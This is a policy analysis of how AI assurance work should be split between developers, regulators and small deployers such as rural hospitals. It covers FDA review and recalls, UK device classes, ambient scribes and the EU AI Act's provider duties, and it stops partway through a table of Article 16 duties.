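# Where AI assurance effort should sit between developers and thinly resourced deployers

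## Developers, deployers and what it takes for a check to catch a failure

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence that an AI system is safe and does what its maker claims. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists three kinds of organisation that can do this work: firms that develop AI systems, firms that deploy them, and outside specialists. Regulators also do some of it before a product goes on sale. How to divide the work is an open question, and it matters most when the organisation using the product is a small hospital, a school or a local council. Such an organisation needs a safe tool as much as a large buyer does but is far less able to check one.

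A small rural hospital might buy software to predict which inpatients will deteriorate. The software uses vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and nurses' notes to score each patient's risk of needing intensive care within a day. The ward team then reviews a list of patients whose scores are above a threshold. If the scores are wrong, or the team misreads them, a patient may get help hours late. Who should catch such problems before they delay care?

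### From the model developer to the ward

Suppose the hospital's software uses a language model to turn nurses' free-text notes into data. A model developer trained the language model for general use, without this hospital in mind. A product developer then adapted it, combined it with a risk calculator and sold the result. Both companies are developers because they build an AI model or product and sell or release it. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses the product in its own work.

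Each organisation in the chain lacks some of the knowledge needed to find failures. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines "downstream developers", companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. In the example, this is the product developer. Such a company may lack the access or information it needs to find the risks its own changes introduce, and the model developer cannot predict every change its customers will make. A hospital that uses the finished product unmodified falls outside the study, but it is in much the same position, because it has not seen inside the product and the product developer has not seen the ward where it is used.

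Upstream assurance is the checking that a developer does, or that a regulator or certifier does on the developer, usually once per product. Downstream assurance is the checking that every deployer has to repeat.

Safety engineers sometimes use "upstream" and "downstream" differently. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), upstream safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do, whatever anyone uses it for, and downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use. The paper uses a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can exert. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Because the same robot poses different hazards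 in different settings, a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, always concerns a stated use in a stated setting.

Deployers know the setting, but McDermid and colleagues point out that analysis in context also requires sight of the design, so in many established fields developers do much of it, under independent scrutiny. Yet developers find this work hard without a particular customer in mind. One of the three advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit at every wheel, at the rear axle and each front wheel, or only at the rear. Covering all the possible arrangements is more complex than analysing one actual car. Similarly, a company that sells hospital software has to consider many different wards. A thorough check needs both the developer's knowledge of the design and the hospital's knowledge of the ward.

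### What a small deployer lacks

A thinly resourced deployer is one without the staff, data or money to test an AI product itself. *Artificial intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025), a policy paper for the US National Rural Health Association, describes rural facilities in this position. Their health data is often sparse, inconsistent and scattered across institutions. They have too few IT staff, their employees already fill several roles, and legal counsel, ethics boards and people who can govern data are scarce. Many AI tools suit the workflows of urban hospitals, so they are less likely to fit rural facilities, which are also the least able to test them. Huang and colleagues want stronger federal oversight partly because these facilities have so little capacity to evaluate AI rigorously.

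More money would not fix the small hospital's shortage of data. Suppose two of its patients a month deteriorate badly enough to need intensive care, and over a year of testing the tool flags 18 of those 24 patients in time, or 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 88%, so the hospital still cannot tell whether the tool is good or misses nearly half of these patients.

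In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) note that evaluating a tool locally takes money, technical expertise and enough patients. They call the result perverse, because those least able to evaluate a tool most need the protection. They still hold that evaluation has to be local, so they want vendors to supply ready-made validation tools and governments to pay for shared infrastructure. They also think it fair to ask whether a hospital that cannot check a tool should be using it. Going without the tool carries its own risk, however, since the same hospital may have few doctors awake at night to notice a patient getting worse.

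Hiring an outside specialist avoids some of these problems, but assurance firms have told the UK government that they cannot get enough information about the systems they have to assess. A company may withhold its training data or model because it fears exposing commercial secrets, puts delivery first, or does not realise what risks its product carries.

### Three kinds of failure

The deterioration tool can fail in three ways, which differ in who can see the failure and who can fix it.

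A shared defect is present in every copy of the product. The developer may have left in a bug that treats a missing blood result as a normal one, or trained the model to predict the wrong thing. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an algorithm with the second kind of defect, which used patients' healthcare spending as a stand-in for their need and so systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developer has the best chance of seeing a shared defect because it holds the training data and the code and can collect results from many sites. It is also the only party that can remove the defect. A hospital that notices the effects can switch the tool off or complain, but it cannot retrain the model.

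A mismatch occurs when a product that works elsewhere does not fit a particular site. The small hospital's laboratory may return results hours later than the laboratories that supplied the training data, or its record system may store oxygen readings in a field that the tool does not use. A model that learned to predict transfers to intensive care may behave oddly in a hospital that has no intensive care unit and sends its sickest patients elsewhere by ambulance. The evidence of a mismatch is in the deployer's own records, even if the deployer lacks the means to examine them. Repair often requires both parties. The hospital can fix a data feed or move the threshold, and if that is not enough, the developer has to recalibrate the model.

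A shared defect can be hard to tell from a mismatch. Bielick and colleagues give Epic's sepsis model, an American product that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example of mismatch. An external evaluation found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. (AUROC is the chance that a tool scores a random patient who will fall ill above a random patient who will not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But a product that performs poorly everywhere would probably also perform poorly at any one hospital, so a hospital needs results from other hospitals, as well as its own, to tell the two problems apart.

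Misuse here means staff errors in using a tool that may itself be working, including over-reliance. Staff may treat a low score as an all-clear, or defer to a high one against their own judgement. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly protect the clinicians from following it. A developer can run experiments like this before sale, but only the hospital can observe how its own staff use the tool. The hospital can also change training, staffing and the rules about who responds to an alert, while the developer can redesign the screen. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore make clinical leaders and the workflow owner accountable at this stage, and the developer and deploying organisation jointly accountable for how the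 model itself behaves.

All three kinds can appear in a tool that worked well at first. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because the data, the users or the product have changed. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. One system, which closely resembles the tool in the example, estimated the risk that an inpatient would need intensive care within 24 hours and scored about 105,000 patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that.

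The calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are spread out as they should be, changed sooner and by more. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower value means that high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low. For this system, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and then to 0.71. The tool still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but its risk estimates became inaccurate, which affects any ward that acts when an estimate crosses a threshold.

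Kopanitsa also found that the decline in calibration was associated far more closely with missing inputs and late data than with patient demographics, with coefficients of −0.42 and −0.35 against −0.05 on a common scale. These are associations from a single organisation, but they still bear on who can detect a decline early, because a hospital can observe missing and late data immediately, before it learns which patients fell ill.

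Vendor updates can change the product even when the ward stays the same. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of US-authorised radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had gone through software-version updates. An update can introduce a defect into every copy at once, or break a data link at only one site. Staff also accept alerts less often as the alerts repeat. A hospital's test results are therefore evidence only about the version it tested and the conditions at the time.

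### Counting the failures a check catches

A requirement to check catches nothing by itself. Somebody has to carry out the check, the check has to reveal the failure, and somebody then has to act. A weakness at any of these steps limits everything after it, so the steps multiply:

failures caught = sum over kinds of (share of failures × completion rate × chance that a completed check reveals the failure × chance that someone acts)

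The completion rate is the share of required checks that organisations carry out. The last factor matters because a hospital may learn that its tool performs poorly but keep using it because it has no replacement. The formula also counts every failure equally, whether a patient died or a nurse made a needless trip, so anyone who cares about severity would want to weight the shares by it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors interact. It compares one upstream check with one check at each site, and assumes that someone acts on every failure a check reveals.

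| Kind of failure | Share of all failures | Upstream check reveals | Completed site check reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defects | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Mismatch | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Misuse | 20% | 10% | 60% |

The developer always carries out the upstream check, because it cannot sell the product otherwise. That check catches 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48, or 48% of failures. If every hospital carried out the site check, it would catch 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.53, or 53%, so the site check is the better procedure when both are always carried out.

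If only a quarter of hospitals carry out their check, it catches a quarter of 53%, or about 13%. More than about 91% of hospitals (0.48 ÷ 0.53) would have to complete it for it to catch more than the upstream check's 48%. Low completion is plausible, since NHS organisations, for instance, leave many of their required risk assessments undone.

At 25% completion, the site check does better than the upstream check on only some of the failures it is good at finding. It catches 15% of misuse failures, compared with 10% for the upstream check, but only 17.5% of mismatch failures, compared with 20% for the upstream check, even though the upstream check is bad at finding them.

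The comparison depends heavily on the share of failures from each cause, and nobody knows the true shares. If shared defects made up only 20% of failures, with mismatch and misuse at 40% each, the upstream check would catch 28% of failures and a fully completed site check 60%. The site check would then catch more than the upstream check at any completion rate above 47%. A person who thinks most AI failures are local will therefore favour site checks at a much lower hospital completion rate than a person who thinks most failures originate with developers.

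When both checks are used, a failure gets through only if both miss it. At 25% completion the site check reveals 10% of shared defects, so if the checks are independent, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of those defects escape. Including mismatch and misuse, calculated the same way, the two checks together catch about 56% of failures. That is eight points more than the 48% caught upstream, and about seven of those points come from mismatch and misuse.

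Independence is a strong assumption. McDermid and colleagues stress common-mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. They expect two AI models with the same training data to share limitations too. A hospital that bases its risk assessment on the developer's own test report has a similar weakness, because the assessment will probably omit whatever the report omits. In the invented example, overlap alone does little harm. Even if the two checks overlapped as much as their catch rates allow, they would catch 54% of failures between them, because each is strong where the other is weak. An assessment copied from the developer's report would do worse, because it would lose most of its ability to reveal mismatch.

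A more serious worry is that the average completion rate overstates how many failures the site check catches if failures are concentrated in hospitals that do not check. The hospitals that carry out checks are disproportionately those with the staff to do it. Bielick and colleagues note that well-resourced US health systems evaluate their predictive models significantly more often than rural ones. If completion is 25% overall but only 10% in the hospitals where the failures occur, the site check catches about 5% of the failures.

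### Paying once and paying at every site

The total cost of site checks also rises with each new customer, while the cost of the upstream check stays the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the upstream check costs £400,000 and each site check costs £10,000. Checking every site would cost as much as the upstream check at 40 hospitals, and ten times as much at 400.

On these figures, the upstream check raises the share of failures caught by 48 percentage points for £400,000, or a little over £8,000 a point. If 100 of the 400 hospitals carry out the site check, they spend a total of £1 million to add eight points, or roughly £125,000 a point. The site checks are poor value on average, but may still be worth doing because the upstream check misses most of the mismatch and misuse that these hospitals find.

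Repeating a check at every hospital is mostly wasteful for shared defects, because 400 hospitals search separately for a flaw that the developer could find once and fix in every copy. A hospital that finds the flaw protects only its own patients unless its report reaches the others. Checks for mismatch do need to be repeated at each hospital, because a test on one hospital's data reveals little about the data feeds at the next.

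An upstream check may also have to be done more than once, because it covers only the version that the developer submitted, and a product with frequent updates needs further upstream work. Each update also raises the question of whether the product still works at each site, so the total cost of site checks grows with the number of hospitals multiplied by the number of versions. Cost also affects the formula, because fewer small hospitals will complete a site check if it is more expensive.

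### What studies actually count

Real values for these factors are hard to find. Researchers mostly count proxies for failures caught, such as completed paperwork, product recalls and incident reports, because organisations keep records of those.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that 43 of them (4.8%) had been recalled. Usage problems were the most common kind, occurring in 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Recalls include only the failures that somebody caught, usually late, so a low recall rate could mean either that the products are safe or that few people are looking for failures.

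Sorting failures by the labels in incident reports can also lead to misuse being counted as device defects. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood glucose monitor with 275 adverse-event reports in the US database. The database labels 231 of these as malfunctions, but many resulted from user error. In one case, the user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips.

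Reports also lack a denominator, a count of how many times people used the device without incident. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that the literature offers no single denominator-based estimate of AI-related harm. They cite an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm, but that percentage doesn't measure the rate of harm among patients.

Even a full count of failures would differ from a count of injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a deployment in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the tool. These results are compatible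 because clinicians and circumstances stop many errors before they reach the patient. The tool may also have prevented some harm, since it fully mitigated an existing risk in 118 encounters.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin find limited evidence on whether governance itself reduces harm to patients, although a 2026 review they cite counted 77 organisational frameworks for governing healthcare AI. Researchers can usually supply only one factor at a time. A survey of paperwork gives a completion rate, and a test on old hospital records gives some idea of what a completed check would reveal. The two figures typically come from different products, and often from different countries, so multiplying them gives a rough guess.

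## What device regulators check before an AI tool is sold

Developers cannot legally skip a regulator's review, so nearly all products covered by device law go through one. The number of failures the review catches depends on what reviewers can learn from the developer's evidence and how many AI tools the law leaves out.

### Intended use, risk class and route to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) begins with a product's intended use, the purpose the developer states or implies in its labelling, instructions and advertising. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device, while software that books appointments is not. The intended use also limits what the developer has to prove. If the developer of the deterioration tool claims that the tool predicts intensive-care transfers among adult inpatients, it needs evidence about adults but not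 children.

The device's risk class comes next. Class I devices carry the least risk, and developers can sell most of them without FDA review. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and class III devices carry a substantial risk of injury or illness. The developer takes one of three routes, depending on the class and whether a similar product is already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of 691 AI devices took each route between 1995 and July 2023.

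| Route | Which devices | What the developer has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, with a similar product already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the earlier product | 668 (96.7%) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, given controls on its particular risks | 20 (2.9%) |
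| Premarket approval | Usually class III | The same assurance from much fuller evidence, normally including clinical trials | 3 (0.4%) |

In the 510(k) route, reviewers compare a new product with an earlier one, called its predicate. They ask whether the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, they also ask whether the differences raise new kinds of safety questions, and whether test data show the new product to be as safe and effective as the predicate. The developer of an AI tool typically supplies software tests and a measurement of the tool's accuracy on stored patient data, and may not need a new clinical study.

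Lin and colleagues point out that the predicate may have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, so small risks can accumulate over generations of devices. For example, if reviewers accept a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity (the share of ill patients that a device detects) as close enough, five generations of devices, each compared only with the one before, could lose ten points without failing the comparison. In one analysis that Lin and colleagues cite, a third of the AI devices cleared this way descended from products with no AI.

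A De Novo application has no predicate, so the developer must identify the risks of the new kind of device and show how to control them. If the application succeeds, later products can use the device as their predicate, so the quality of that one review affects them too. Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and almost no AI device has taken it.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters are for radiology. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the agency finds entries mainly by searching its decision summaries for AI-related terms. The list can therefore miss a device whose summary does not mention AI.

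The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* found no product on the September list that uses generative AI or a large language model. Lin and colleagues had earlier classed two of their 691 devices as generative, so the count depends on how "generative" is defined. By either count, the deterioration tool would be unusual because it uses a language model to read the nurses' notes. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking for views on how to assess generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

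### Updates under a change control plan

A developer normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a scanner better than a model that its developer wants to retrain every year. Under a US law passed in 2022, the developer can instead describe future changes in its application, in a predetermined change control plan.

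For AI devices, the FDA asks for a plan in which the developer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for building, testing and releasing each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol.

The plan for the deterioration tool might allow yearly retraining on recent records. Its protocol might require each new version, before release, to reach an AUROC of at least 0.80 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 on records from ten hospitals, without doing much worse for any age or ethnic group. The developer would need a new review to sell the tool for children, because that would be a new use.

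With such a plan, the FDA reviews the developer's test in advance, and the developer assesses the results itself. This is reasonable if the test is good, since reviewers could hardly repeat a full assessment for every update to 1,600 products. But the developer's testing will find only the defects the protocol covers. A new version could pass on ten hospitals' records and still break the data feed at an eleventh. The plan can allow versions adapted to individual sites, which might help a small hospital with unusual patients or an unusual laboratory. Testing that version would still require enough of the hospital's own data.

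A change control plan allows a developer to update a model but does not require updates. The model that Kopanitsa followed lost its calibration even though nobody had changed it, and permission to retrain it would have helped only if somebody had noticed the decline and acted. According to Scott, Prebula and Kontos in *AI as health care*, the FDA increasingly expects developers to monitor devices after sale for this reason. They also list final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities for 2026.

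### What the FDA publishes and what its reviewers see

When the FDA authorises a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. Lin and colleagues read these summaries for all 691 devices in their study. The summaries for 71.8% of the devices included no results from a safety assessment, and those for 91.3% included no assessment of bias, such as accuracy by sex, age or ethnic group. Nearly half did not state the study design. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial, and only three had data on patient outcomes.

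Reporting has improved on bias but worsened on safety. The share of summaries with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, while the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

These figures measure disclosure, so the seven in ten devices with no reported safety assessment may still have had one. Carey reports that the FDA does not release most of the information in an application. Its reviewers see the full submission, and the agency says in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that they evaluate whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use. Lin and colleagues accept that the summaries may be incomplete but expect them to include most safety and efficacy data.

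For shared defects, what the reviewers saw matters more than what the FDA published, because finding a bug helps patients just as much when the file is confidential. The published summary matters more for mismatch, because a rural hospital needs to know whether the developer tested the product at similar hospitals. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 81.6% of summaries did not give the number of test sites. Among those that did, the median was four.

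The studies were also fairly small, with a median of 300 participants among devices that reported a sample size. If 30 of those 300 had the disease and the device detected 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 63% to 90%. That is only slightly more precise than the estimate the small hospital could get from its own 24 cases in a year. Developers often add ill patients to a test set to make the estimate more precise. With 150 ill patients and the same 80% detection rate, the interval would narrow to between 73% and 86%, but the mix of patients would be less like that on an ordinary ward.

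Confidentiality is a less convincing explanation for the shortage of clinical trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature as well as the FDA's database, and found that only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial and only three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Searches like this miss some work, especially when a product changes its name, but a developer with a successful trial has good reason to publicise it. A typical authorisation is therefore good evidence that a tool can do its technical task on the developer's data, but much weaker evidence that patients do better when a hospital uses it.

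### Recalls as a test of approval

If stronger evidence before sale prevents failures, devices with clinical studies should have fewer recalls. Ren and colleagues tested this with 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They linked each device to the FDA's database of adverse-event reports and to manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries, then modelled the time from authorisation to recall. For the 43 recalled devices, the median time to recall was 458 days.

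Manufacturers recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%), 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%), and 13 of the 180 for which this information was missing (7.2%). The raw recall rate was about three times as high for devices without a study as for devices with one.

Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between the devices. In the table below, a hazard ratio of 2 means that recalls occur at twice the rate of the comparison group, other things being equal. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within the credible interval.

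| Characteristic | Adjusted hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| European safety notice only, compared with no report in either database | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported usage problem | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Reports with too little information to classify | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| Reports in both databases, compared with neither | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
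| Ineligible for review by an outside body in place of the FDA | 1.67 | 0.86 to 5.05 |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84 to 5.20 |
| Missing information about a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Ineligible to report malfunctions in grouped summaries | 0.48 | 0.13 to 1.09 |

Only the top two intervals exclude 1, the value for no difference, and the second barely does. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as associated with recall if the model's estimated probability that its ratio was above 1 was at least 80%, which is a fairly low threshold. They call missing study information one of the most significant factors, but that seems generous for a ratio of 1.39 with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

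Little of the raw gap remains in the predictions for a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware and has no reported problems. The estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where that information is missing. The intervals overlap almost entirely.

Hardware may account for some of the difference between the raw and adjusted results. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of standalone software. If the combined products also lacked clinical studies more often, the raw comparison would partly reflect hardware faults. The statistical method also pulls weak associations towards 1, which means no association, to avoid false positives. This matters with only 43 recalls.

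However, this adjustment may hide some of the effect of not testing. The model controls for problems reported after sale, and those problems may be how poor evidence leads to a recall. For example, if an untested product confuses its users and the manufacturer then recalls it, controlling for usage problems removes part of the harm from the estimate. The data are consistent with clinical studies preventing some recalls, but they cannot show how many.

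Usage problems were reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, only slightly more than software problems (11) or faulty output (10). A device can be counted in more than one category. The reported problems may have had nothing to do with the recalls, and 22 of the devices had no report in either database.

Lin and colleagues instead looked at the reasons given for 113 recalls and found that 85 involved software. Examples included flipped images, wrong doses and a system that could bring up another patient's scan. One product accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls. Most of these recalls seem to involve defects that were present in every copy and had passed the FDA's review. Recalls and problem reports point to different kinds of failure, which makes sense because a manufacturer can correct a bug in every copy but has less reason to recall a product when a few wards misread its scores.

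For the same reason, recalls are a poor guide to the failures that worry a small hospital. A tool that works badly on one rural ward, even for years, is unlikely to prompt a recall. Some recalls have nothing to do with AI, such as those over a cracked probe handle or scanner grease that showed up on images. Each recalled device also counts once in the rate, whether the fault exposed thousands of patients or none. Raw percentages make recent products look better than they should, because a device that the FDA authorised a few months before the study ended had little time to be recalled.

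### Clinical decision support that the FDA does not review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and CITI Program both summarise the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical references, and it must support a professional's decision without taking it over. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

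The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added requirements with no basis in the statute. The FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size. The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

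The deterioration tool would probably still need FDA review because its warnings call for action within hours. Software for time-critical use can trigger FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A less time-sensitive product might not need review, for instance one that suggests which discharged patients a nurse should phone and lists its reasons.

Supporters of the exemption can argue that doctors have always used textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator had reviewed, and that reviewing every digital equivalent would delay useful products for little gain. This argument depends on clinicians checking the reasons behind a product's advice. That check is the main safeguard for exempt products, and the experimental evidence for it is weak. In the randomised study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from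 biased AI advice. An explanation that leaves out a shared defect will not help a doctor find it either.

### Self-declared devices in the UK

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system, but private certifiers called approved bodies, much like the EU's notified bodies, must certify devices in class IIa and above. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA.

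Software can easily end up in class I. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) puts software for direct diagnosis in class IIa, including software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis. Software that monitors vital signs for immediate danger goes into class IIb, so the deterioration tool would probably need outside certification. Other medical software generally falls into class I.

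Fortune (2025) reported that a tool in this lowest class, class I, produced a false diagnosis for an NHS patient. The rules require a clinician to review such a tool's output. The tool's class I status rested on the assumption that this review would work, but staff at the practice apparently failed to correct the errors before they entered the patient's record.

Nobody knows how common such failures are. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that many AI products are self-declared class I devices, which leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood. The commission wants more scrutiny of some of these products and a staged route to full authorisation. Even ABHI, the trade body for British device companies, has complained that enforcement in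 this class has been especially hard to see.

### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In July 2026 the MHRA confirmed that a scribe is not a medical device if its developer intends it only to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself is a device. For products outside the medical device rules, the MHRA leaves healthcare users to consider what information and practices they need for safe deployment.

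Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, so two identical products can have different legal status. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises becomes a device when its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians objects to this in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. It argues that a summary already involves a judgement about what matters clinically, however the product is advertised, and that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals.

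The exemption has a stronger basis for scribes than for risk scores, because the clinician took part in the conversation and can compare the note with what she remembers, whereas she cannot work out a risk score in her head. But she has to read the note closely, and an omission is harder to spot than a wrong word. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, started looking into scribes after patients complained of errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result, so the patient was told of nerve damage the test had not found. Another recorded an instruction to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. According to Stanciuc, patients were often the ones who spotted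 the mistakes.

These are individual cases, so they don't establish an error rate. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests on two simulated consultations and found that scribes recommended by the government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. This suggests that a central test could have found such problems with little effort. England had 27 different scribes in use by August 2026, and testing each one on a shared set of simulated consultations would take far less work than having every hospital devise its own test.

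Classifying every scribe as a device might not have led to that test. Previously, a supplier needed class I registration to join the NHS's list of self-certified scribes, and that registration is based on the manufacturer's own declaration. The MHRA's decision therefore freed some developers from legal duties, such as keeping technical files and reporting serious incidents, but their products probably would not have been independently examined anyway.

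NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, says hospital boards should assess clinical safety, train staff, monitor risks and have a way to review any new function that might turn an AI scribe into a medical device. A large hospital trust may have a digital safety team that can follow a supplier's updates closely enough to do this, but a small one may not.

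The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, has opened an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals. It has no findings yet and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that ways of reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal emerging risks. The MHRA's reporting scheme received only five reports about scribes in a year, according to HSJ.

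### How far one review protects every buyer

The case for approval is strongest for the buyers with the fewest resources. Regulators can demand files that developers refuse to show to hospitals and assurance firms, and they employ specialists whom a rural hospital could not hire. One review covers every customer, so small hospitals get the same protection as large ones.

For shared defects, the evidence is reasonably consistent with this argument. The 43 recalls show that some bugs get through review, but they can't establish whether review works, because recall data don't include the faulty products the FDA stopped or the faults developers fixed because they expected a review. Measuring those would require the history of rejected, withdrawn and amended applications.

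The argument is weaker for mismatch and misuse. A study at four hospitals cannot show how a tool will perform at several hundred others, and a test on stored records does not involve the nurses who will respond to the alerts. The FDA could help with mismatch with little effort by requiring every summary to describe the test hospitals, the number of patients and the results for each main group. A small hospital could at least see whether the developer had tested the product at a similar hospital, without running its own study.

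The case for upstream checks is weaker still because they benefit only buyers of products that the law covers. In the invented example from the previous section, the upstream check caught 48% of failures. If a third of a hospital's AI tools fell outside review and failures were spread evenly across its tools, the check would catch only 32%. Site checks would then catch more failures than the upstream check at completion rates above about 60%, instead of 91%.

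## How the EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI in force since August 2024, covers both the software a hospital uses to predict which patients will deteriorate and the software it might use to choose its nurses. Device law covers only the first. The Act gives one set of duties to a system's developer, which it calls the provider, and another to the deployer. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the final wording is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

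The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is, or helps to keep safe, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale, such as many medical devices. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028. Nobody has had to follow these rules yet, so there is no record of how well they catch failures.

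Suppose a small public hospital in the EU wants to buy a tool that reads applications for nursing posts and ranks the candidates.

### The provider's duties

Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, makes the provider responsible for many requirements set out in other articles. The main ones are below, each with an example of what it might involve for the recruitment tool.

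| Article | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Work out how the tool could treat candidates unfairly, then test for it |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Check whether past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Record the design, the data and the test results for the authorities |
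| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Store a trace of each ranking |
| 13 | Supply instructions for use | State how accurate the tool is and when it is likely to fail |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let a recruiter question and override a ranking |
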